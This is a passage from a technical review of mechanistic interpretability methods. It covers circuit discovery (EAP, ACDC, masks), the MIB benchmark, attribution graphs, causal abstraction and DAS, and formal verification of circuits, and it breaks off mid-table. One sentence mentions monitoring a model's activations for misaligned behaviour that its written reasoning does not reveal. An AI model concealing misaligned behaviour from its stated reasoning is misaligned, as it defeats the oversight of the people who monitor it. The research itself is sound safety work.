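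The formula gives the exact effect of patching one component only if that component alone moves along the path. Moving each component alone would again take separate runs, so the practical methods move many components together. EAP-IG-inputs (IG stands for integrated gradients) gradually changes the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens and takes every component's gradient at each step. EAP-IG-activations changes the internal activations one layer at a time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses five steps. For Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, EAP-IG-inputs then takes about five passes and EAP-IG-activations about 160. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also includes EAP-GP, which can do better where the straight path crosses flat regions but takes roughly twice as much computation.

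Moving components together also changes what the score measures. Suppose two units a and b both fall from 1 to 0:

| Output | Patch one unit | Patch both | Gradient at the start | Averaged gradient, both moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab (both units needed) | −1 for either | −1 | −1 each | −1/2 each |
| a + b − ab (one is enough) | 0 for either | −1 | 0 each | −1/2 each |

In both rows, the single gradient matches the effect of patching one unit, but the averaged gradient doesn't. However, the averaged scores add up to the effect of patching both units, and they give credit to units that can replace each other. This probably makes them more useful for removing many components at once.

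### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to produce a given behaviour. We test a circuit by patching everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes is the internal version of a sufficient set, and finding a small one involves a similar search.

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy et al. published in 2023, removes connections greedily. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, patching one connection at a time. If a patch changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, the connection stays patched while ACDC tests the rest. As a result, when either of two units is enough on its own, ACDC removes whichever it reaches first and keeps the other. The resulting circuit works, but it depends on the order of the search and leaves out the backup unit. ACDC also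 needs about one run per connection for each prompt.

A faster approach is to score all the connections with EAP or EAP-IG and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores only have to rank the connections correctly. On a task about Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only about 27% of the variance in the true effects, yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports from earlier work. But thresholding scores each connection separately. When either of two units is enough to produce the behaviour, exact patching gives both a score of 0, so a threshold would remove both.

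Mask-learning methods evaluate many connections at once. Each connection gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its original activation gets through. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while penalising their total. The final step rounds each number to 0 (out) or 1 (in). One such method, edge pruning, found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP but had less than half as many connections, and it also ran on a 13-billion-parameter model. But gradient descent can get stuck on a poor mask, and none of these methods is best on every task. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes a method that learns from the original prompts alone. It recovered a published IOI circuit in GPT-2 better than ACDC did, but did worse on a task about comparing numbers.

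### The 2025 benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. (It has a separate track for aligning a network's internals with the variables of a simpler model.) The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a challenging set. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

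f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the full network. The benchmark measures f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f itself, so higher is better.

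These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
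| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory | Too much memory |

EAP approximates exact patching, yet it produced much better circuits in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit and tested how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Exact patching scored 0.28, lower than assigning random scores to connections (0.44), while EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81. Exact patching may have done poorly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many together. Even perfect estimates of single effects may therefore produce a bad circuit.

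The low scores in the table are also less impressive than they look, because CMD averages over all circuit sizes, and most of those sizes are large. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would be 0.035, about the same as most of the scores for GPT-2. Its smallest working circuit might still have 1,600 connections, and few people would call that a readable explanation, though the score may be fair for a benchmark.

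CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer can outperform the full network. EAP-IG-inputs averages 1.56 over the eleven pairs of model and task, compared with 0.93 for EAP, and reaches 3.20 for Gemma on IOI. A circuit that triples the logit difference contains components that help produce the right answer, but it doesn't accurately describe what the whole model does.

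### What has improved since

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. The best entry for CPR averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask, which raised CPR for GPT-2 on IOI from 2.30 to 2.43. Another entry discarded connections whose effects changed sign between data samples, and used integer programming to choose the circuit. Its CMD scores were among the best on several tasks, but its score of 0.45 for Llama on MCQA was worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

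Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method called RelP on Llama in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. RelP takes one backward pass but treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants. For example, many language models use units that output xσ(x), and RelP freezes σ(x) at its actual value. If x rises from −1.28 to 0, the output rises by 0.28. An ordinary gradient gives an estimate of zero because the curve is flat at −1.28, while RelP gives 0.28, which is exact here only because the new value of x is 0. RelP's average CMD over the five Llama tasks was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's and slightly better than the 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs. On the challenging ARC questions, RelP scored 0.15, compared with 0.18 for EAP.

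*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses interactions between components, which exact patching misses. Its method, JuntaLearner, had an average CMD of about 0.24 over twelve pairs of model and task, compared with 0.92 for another method, MAttr. It also beat exact patching of single components on a combined measure of faithfulness. We can't compare 0.24 directly with the table above, because these circuits consist of whole components, and including a component brings in all its connections. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes another approach, with scores similar to those of EAP-IG.

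Progress on the benchmark since 2025 has been modest. CMD scores on IOI and arithmetic had little room to improve, and the gains on the harder ARC questions are a few hundredths. The clearest advance is probably in speed, since RelP matches or beats slower methods with a single backward pass.

### What to put in place of an activation

All these results depend on what replaces the removed activations. Instead of a counterfactual value, researchers sometimes use zero (zero ablation), the average over a dataset (mean ablation), or a learned value that does as little damage as possible (optimal ablation). For GPT-2 on IOI, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal values. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours counterfactual values, because the benchmark also used them to evaluate every circuit. It still shows that a circuit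 found with one replacement may do badly when evaluated with another.

A common argument for counterfactual values is that the component takes them on some input, which may not be true of its average. In the majority network, for example, Q averages 1/8 over the eight inputs but never equals 1/8. But patching in a realistic value can still create an unrealistic combination of values. When we patch Q to 0 on (1,1,1), P and Q are both 0 while all three inputs are 1, which never happens without patching. As with masked photographs, we still learn what the network does under the intervention, but we may not learn how it works on ordinary prompts, because we may have triggered a backup that is normally inactive.

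The counterfactual prompt also helps to define the question. Mueller and colleagues note that if we replace a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. The choice of counterfactual resembles the choice of the set K in Halpern's definition of explanation, and the remedy is the same. The analyst should state the contrast and not treat the result as *the* circuit for IOI. Asiaee proposes writing every reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that the circuit depends on the threshold, the output measure and the direction of patching, though researchers usually report a single fixed circuit.

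Another reply is to avoid the choice by replacing the model's whole internal state at one point with its state from another prompt, which *Whose Effect Is It?* recommends as a reference. This needs no learned values, but it can't show which component mattered, and the result still depends on the other prompt. It seems more useful to repeat the test with several replacements. Arora and colleagues did this when they had no counterfactual prompts, and RelP found smaller faithful circuits than integrated gradients with both mean and zero ablation. Even a circuit that passes several such tests could fail on an untested input, which is why *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verification to find circuits with provable guarantees.

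### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs may be faithful and still hard to read, since one MLP can do thousands of unrelated things. An attribution graph traces effects through a replacement model with more readable parts. Ameisen et al. (2025) replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs using a large dictionary of "features", of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. To build a graph for one prompt:

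1. Run the original model and save its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their saved values.
3. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add the difference as an error term. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Compute the effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. After step 2 these direct effects are linear, so the gradient gives them exactly.
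5. Remove weak features and connections, and keep the error terms as separate nodes.

The exact match in step 3 can be misleading. If an MLP outputs 5 and the features account for 4, the error term is 1, and the graph doesn't explain where that 1 came from. The error term also stays fixed when we change a feature in the replacement, but the same change in the original model could alter the gap. Without error terms, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model that Ameisen et al. studied had the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular token. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to explain this in GPT-2 with additional transcoders for attention.

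An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by intervening on the original model. For example, a graph may suggest that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first identifies Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey et al. (2025) replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but it doesn't test the rest of the graph. Lindsey et al. also reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

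Arora and colleagues avoid the transcoders' errors by tracing effects between the model's own neurons. They linearise the model only to compute scores, and evaluate every circuit on the original model. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, such as whether "are" or "is" should follow "The parents". They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values to see whether the behaviour survived, then replaced the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The task is simple, but the result weakens the case for learning a separate dictionary first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, arguing as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers should study them directly.

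Some of the largest research groups no longer make a complete account of a model's mechanisms their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. This has proven difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misaligned behaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. A partial explanation can be useful for such work if researchers have tested it on the behaviour in question.

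## Explaining a network by a simpler causal model that roughly matches it

The Dallas experiment in effect compared a language model with a much smaller causal model, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. Changing the state from Texas to California had the same effect on the answer in both. If the results match for every corresponding intervention, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. Usually some don't match, so we need a measure of the error.

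### Intervening before or after simplifying

A simpler model of the earlier majority network replaces its hidden units, P (exactly two inputs are 1) and Q (all three are), with one variable, S, which is 1 when at least two inputs are 1. The output copies S. Two maps connect the models:

- τ turns a state of the network into a state of the simpler model. It keeps the inputs and the output, and sets S to 1 if P or Q is 1.
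- ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the simpler model. For example, setting P to 1 and Q to 0 becomes setting S to 1.

Some interventions have no counterpart. If we set only P to 0, S still depends on Q, so we haven't set S to any particular value. The definition therefore covers only a stated set of allowed interventions. As Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) put it in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, a simpler model H is an exact abstraction of a network L if, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

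τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

L(u, i) is the state of the network after the intervention, and τ_U translates the context. On the left we intervene on the network and then simplify the result, while on the right we simplify first and then intervene on the simpler model. For instance, on the input (1,1,1), the network outputs 0 when we set P and Q to 0, and the simpler model outputs 0 when we set S to 0. The equation holds for every joint setting of P and Q, so the abstraction is exact. The earlier explanation, with P alone in place of S, failed on 11 of the 64 swaps between inputs, but swapping P and Q together gives the predicted result on all 64.

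### Average error and worst-case error

Beckers and colleagues think that most scientific models are only approximate abstractions. Their main example is El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that climate scientists describe with a few categories of wind and sea temperature instead of readings from thousands of locations. They measure the error as the largest distance between the two sides of the equation over all contexts and allowed interventions. If there are several ways to translate contexts, they use the one that gives the smallest error. A model is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is at most α, and an exact abstraction if it is 0.

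When the contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over contexts but still take the worst case over interventions. A variant uses the probability that the distance is at least β, which suits someone who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. One intervention on the simpler model can also correspond to many on the detailed one. For example, we could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but an ordinary heater wouldn't do that. They therefore allow a second average, over the likely ways of carrying out each intervention.

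These choices matter a great deal for a bad explanation of the majority classifier, "the output equals A". It is right on six of the eight inputs and wrong on (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). Count the distance as 1 when the predicted output is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let all eight inputs be equally likely:

| Measure of error | Only A may be set | A, B and C may be set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input, worst intervention | 1 | 1 |
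| Average input, worst intervention | 1/4 | 1 |
| Average input, average intervention | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The middle row differs between the columns because setting A to 0 and both B and C to 1 makes the prediction wrong in every context. In the bottom row, the new values are uniformly random.

Researchers who study neural networks mostly use an average of the last kind, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). To calculate it, they take pairs of inputs, each made up of a base and a source. For each pair, they run the network on the base, but set the part that is supposed to hold a variable to the value it has when the network runs on the source. They then make the same swap in the simpler model. IIA is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree.

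We can test the explanation "the output equals A" by replacing the value of A in a base input with its value in a source input. With base (0,1,0) and source (1,1,1), the network receives (1,1,0) and outputs 1, as the explanation predicts. With base (0,0,0) and the same source, it receives (1,0,0) and outputs 0, although the explanation predicts 1. The prediction matches the output for 48 of the 64 ordered pairs, so the IIA is 75%. Every failure occurs when the network receives (1,0,0) or (0,1,1), so despite this score, the explanation would always be wrong for a user who had only these two inputs.

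Beckers and colleagues have good reason not to insist on the worst case, since abstractions are often meant to ignore rare exceptions. The ideal gas law is useful even though it fails for gases far from equilibrium, but physicists know roughly where it fails. We can't tell from an IIA of 75% where an explanation fails, and with a trained network we usually don't know in advance.

### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

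So far we have known which units hold each variable. In a trained network, one variable may be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may contribute to several variables. Suppose that two neurons hold two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, with the values 0.71(X + Y) and 0.71(Y − X). We want to copy X from a source where X = 1 and Y = 0 into a base where X = 0 and Y = 1:

| State | First neuron | Second neuron |
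|---|---|---|
| Base (X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Source (X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| What we want (X = 1, Y = 1) | 1.41 | 0 |

Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second turns the base into the source, which changes Y as well as X. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are X and Y. We can then swap the first coordinate, rotate back, and get the state we want.

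Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger et al. introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation. If h_b and h_s are a layer's activations on the base and the source, the new activation is

h = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b),

where R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. This replaces the base's values along those k directions and leaves the rest alone. The network then computes its output from h. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the answer predicted by the simpler model. The network's own weights stay fixed. We then measure IIA on new pairs.

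Gradient descent avoids a search through all possible sets of neurons, but the user still has to try different values of k. A version called boundless DAS learns k as well. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 according to whether it lies inside a movable boundary, and gradually sharpens the boundary until every weight is 0 or 1. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, say this change makes the method more scalable. Training only the rotation also helps. For Llama-3.1 8B, whose layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token, a full rotation matrix has about 17 million entries, while the model has eight billion weights.

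### From Alpaca to pronouns

In 2023, Wu et al. applied boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two limits and found that it used two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. This was an early sign that the method could work on a model of that size. DAS also did best at locating variables in Mueller et al.'s 2025 benchmark.

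In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used boundless DAS on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A typical prompt refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It might reuse the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she") or follow the stereotype for the job ("he"). Trinley and colleagues wrote a simple causal model for each strategy and looked for a matching subspace in every second layer.

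They found one for every strategy in every model, with a best IIA between 0.60 and 1.00. But these scores come from a mixed dataset in which two strategies can predict the same pronoun. On datasets designed to separate the strategies, the first strategy's score in Gemma-2 9B fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.60. In Qwen2.5 7B, all three strategies scored at least 0.82 on all three datasets.

Three rival strategies can all score highly in one model, because each score only shows that some subspace can push the output towards the pronoun that the strategy predicts, and a network can contain several such subspaces. To find out whether the subspaces were distinct, Trinley and colleagues froze each rotation and tested it on the other datasets. The rotation for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which tended to succeed and fail together and so may well correspond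 to much the same subspace.

Trinley and colleagues also report that a weighted mixture of the strategies accounts for 91–99.5% of the behaviour of ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. This figure measures how similar the mixture's predicted probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's real ones after patching a layer's whole activation. It isn't an IIA and doesn't use the learned rotations. The first strategy alone still scores at least 86% in nine of the ten models, so even a partial explanation scores highly on this measure. A full search over layers with DAS took too much computation for the largest models.

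### Different explanations for different inputs

An explanation that fits only some inputs can still be useful if we know which ones. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides the inputs into groups and explains each group with a different simple model. Inputs that none of these models fits go to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the answer. The coverage of the combined explanation is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

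In the majority classifier, "the output equals A" is perfectly accurate for swaps among the four inputs where B and C differ, but adding any other input to the group introduces errors. A second model, "the output equals the value that B and C share", is perfectly accurate for swaps of B and C together among the four inputs where they agree. Each model alone covers 50% of the inputs at 100% accuracy, and together they cover all of them. If we accept 75% accuracy, the first model covers every input by itself, and we no longer distinguish the inputs where B and C agree from those where they differ.

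To build the groups for a network, Pîslar and colleagues test each simple model on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. For each model, they start with the inputs that did best and add more until the average accuracy would fall below a threshold. They keep the largest group and repeat with the remaining inputs.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could locate each number in the first four layers, but only the total in layer 11. In the layers between, causal models with a partial sum, such as the first two numbers added together, were only partly accurate. At layer 7, combined causal models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was 90% or more, but had no advantage at 80%. On a second task, evaluating logical expressions with two variables, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs at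 100% accuracy, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%.

These gains are probably too optimistic. Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups and scored them on the same swaps, and selecting the inputs where an explanation happens to work raises its score. The logic task has only 64 inputs, or 4,096 ordered pairs, while DAS had about 2.9 million free parameters because it searched for a 256-dimensional subspace of an 11,520-dimensional space. The definition of coverage also has no penalty for using more models, so an analyst could keep adding them until every input had its own.

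Li and colleagues address the first problem by training a classifier to predict, for unseen inputs, whether an explanation will hold. In one test, Gemma-2 2B read a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. This explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last, but badly for the six in between. IIA was 90% on unseen inputs selected by a classifier that used the position, and 98% when the classifier used features from inside the network.

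Splitting the inputs can also show how to correct an explanation. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and found an internal site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The explanation worked mainly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false, much as "the output equals A" works when B and C differ. On those inputs the answer is o₃, so the site held o₃. Adding "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable and repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula.

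A high score within a group counts as evidence only if the group includes swaps that should change the answer, though. Li and colleagues tried to locate the language associated with a city in Llama-3.1 8B, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. It was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect on the output would pass the same test. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure of the method that found the subspace.

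### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given some mild assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
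- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order.

To see why such a map can exist, suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable. Because different inputs give different activations, the map can identify the input from the activation. It can then compute the variable's value, store it in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to record the input. A swap combines the variable's value on one input with the identity of another. If the swap changes the value, this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes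 to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps by replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network. In their first task, a small network had to decide whether the objects in two pairs matched in both pairs or in neither. With a rotation, the accuracy of two candidate algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were easier to find. The nonlinear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

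They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task (IOI). The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. A nonlinear map matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The untrained models can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

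A third algorithm for the first task, which copies the first object into a variable, stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small. On the name task, the learned map worked on new sentences but failed when they contained names absent from training. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

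### What would make a match informative

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They think a match under any map can count as implementing an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it still gives someone a way to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to help with. The failure on unfamiliar names supports this argument. They also cite Huang et al. (2025), who used linear maps to predict how models would behave on unusual versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

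This seems a good answer for anyone who wants predictions, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a perfect IIA identifies the algorithm a network uses. It also doesn't specify how new the test inputs must be, and a researcher who tested Sutter and colleagues' maps only on new sentences would have reported a success.

Another response is to keep the map linear. A useful measure should rise as the model learns the task. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map roughly did this during training, while the most powerful nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too. Using few directions leaves less room for this. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses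 DAS with a single direction.

Linearity is also an assumption about the network, and it can be false. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols in a single vector and mark each symbol's position by the magnitude of its representation, so no rotation can separate the symbols by position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, but a method restricted to linear maps would have trouble finding one.

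A different restriction allows nonlinear maps but limits what they can mix. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) divides a network's internal representation into blocks, one for each variable of the simpler model. It proves that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on these blocks only if it works within each block separately, apart from reordering the coordinates. For example, let two blocks hold one bit each, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. In the new coordinates, setting x₁ to 0 means copying the second bit into the first, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value.

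Fixing the blocks first would prevent the trick behind the theorem. If a map works within each block and we swap a whole block, the inverse map undoes the map exactly. Whichever map we chose, the network receives the source's activations in that block and the base's activations everywhere else. The map therefore can't change the network's output or learn the task. An analyst could still cheat by trying many ways of dividing the network and reporting the best, so the choice of blocks has to be based on something other than the swaps. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks are known, and their experiment used only small synthetic models.

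Researchers can fit the map to a hypothesis about how the network represents its input, without using the swaps. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks trained to manipulate sequences of letters. The hypothesis is that an activation combines each letter with its role, such as its place in the sequence. After fitting the map, the researchers edited individual letters inside the activations, and the networks' outputs changed as predicted almost every time. Such a success is stronger evidence than the same score from DAS, because the map was not trained to make the interventions work.

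## Proving or testing a bound on the error

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as an average over a sample of prompts, which can hide severe failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by comparing three published circuits with the full models on a million pairs of an input and a source of patched values. On the name-completion task (IOI), the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's output distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may become active when the prompt is romantic. The circuit for a task about comparing years did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

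A sample can bound a percentile of the error instead of its average. The largest error among 59 independent random cases is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. But the remaining 5% of cases could have much larger errors, and the bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution. For example, the IOI dataset has only eight objects for people to give, so sampling from it can't show what the circuit does with a ninth.

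An average error also covers only the interventions included in it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It counted a circuit as better if it agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts when activations from other prompts were patched in outside the circuit. Among circuits from four discovery methods, including EAP and ACDC, the worse circuit got the better score on a standard faithfulness metric in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is expected, because the metric compares whole output distributions and the test compares only answers. But the intervention used in the metric also mattered. Among edited versions of the circuit that compares years, the worse one got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the metric patched in activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it patched in zeros.

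Choosing a circuit because it scored well adds another error. Suppose 1,000 candidate circuits each match the model on 80% of prompts, and we test each on its own random sample of 100. The best score will typically be about 92%, just by luck. Three methods published in 2026 replace the average score with different guarantees.

### Verifying a circuit over a whole region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Like the exact search for actual causes, they bound the output over a whole region and split the region if the bounds are too loose. A verifier normally examines one network, but faithfulness is about the difference between two. The method therefore joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. In the copy, everything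 outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as 0. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every input z in the region,

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ t,

where both outputs are scores for the correct class and t is the tolerance.

Suppose the network outputs 3z and the circuit outputs 2.9z, with z between 0 and 10. Bounding their outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 30 and 0 to 29, which allow a gap as large as 30. Joining them lets the verifier use the same z for both, so the gap is 0.1z, which is at most 1.

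A similar pairing can be used to check robustness to patched values. The network runs on any input z in the region, while the circuit runs on one fixed image x, with activations outside the circuit patched in from the network's run on z. The verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within t of the network's output on x for every z in the region. With a third branch, it can check robustness to inputs and patches together.

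The experiments used four small image networks. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images, and every pixel could change slightly within the region (by up to 0.01 for handwritten digits). Both the ordinary and the verified search started with the whole network and removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit still agreed with the network. The ordinary search checked agreement on the three images, while the verified search checked it over the whole region.

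| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit | Verified circuit | Ordinary circuits that fail verification | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 72.4% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 53.5% | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 90.5% | 3 minutes |

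The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but finding them takes longer than an ordinary search, which takes less than a second. The failure rates leave out the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

This comparison puts the ordinary search at a disadvantage, because that search used no altered images. Testing a few hundred of them would have taken little computation and might have caught many of the failures. A failure also means only that the score moved by more than the tolerance, so a circuit that fails can still give the right label. When the search and the check instead required the winning digit to keep half its lead over the runner-up, only 27% of the ordinary circuits failed.

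Circuits found with zero or mean ablation failed the check on patched values 37–67% of the time. That check seems weaker than it sounds, because the patches come from images almost identical to x. If x were the only image allowed, every patched value would equal the value it replaced, and even an empty circuit would pass. Reducing the allowed pixel change from 0.01 to 0.005 cut the average size of verified circuits for digits from 17.0 to 11.3 neurons, and one run of a related experiment returned an empty circuit. The proof doesn't cover patches from a different image, which would correspond to the usual patching test in language models.

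Widening the region extends the guarantee to more inputs but makes the circuit larger. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05, the circuits with verified input robustness needed 29 of the 34 neurons on average, which made them hardly simpler than the network.

### Four grades of minimality

A verified circuit can still contain components that it doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies to circuits the three grades of minimality described earlier for sets of inputs, along with a weaker one, quasi-minimality. The paper's example is a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

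- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1, so it equals x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Checks needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁, v₆ | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about n²/2 |
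| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | n, if faithfulness is monotonic |
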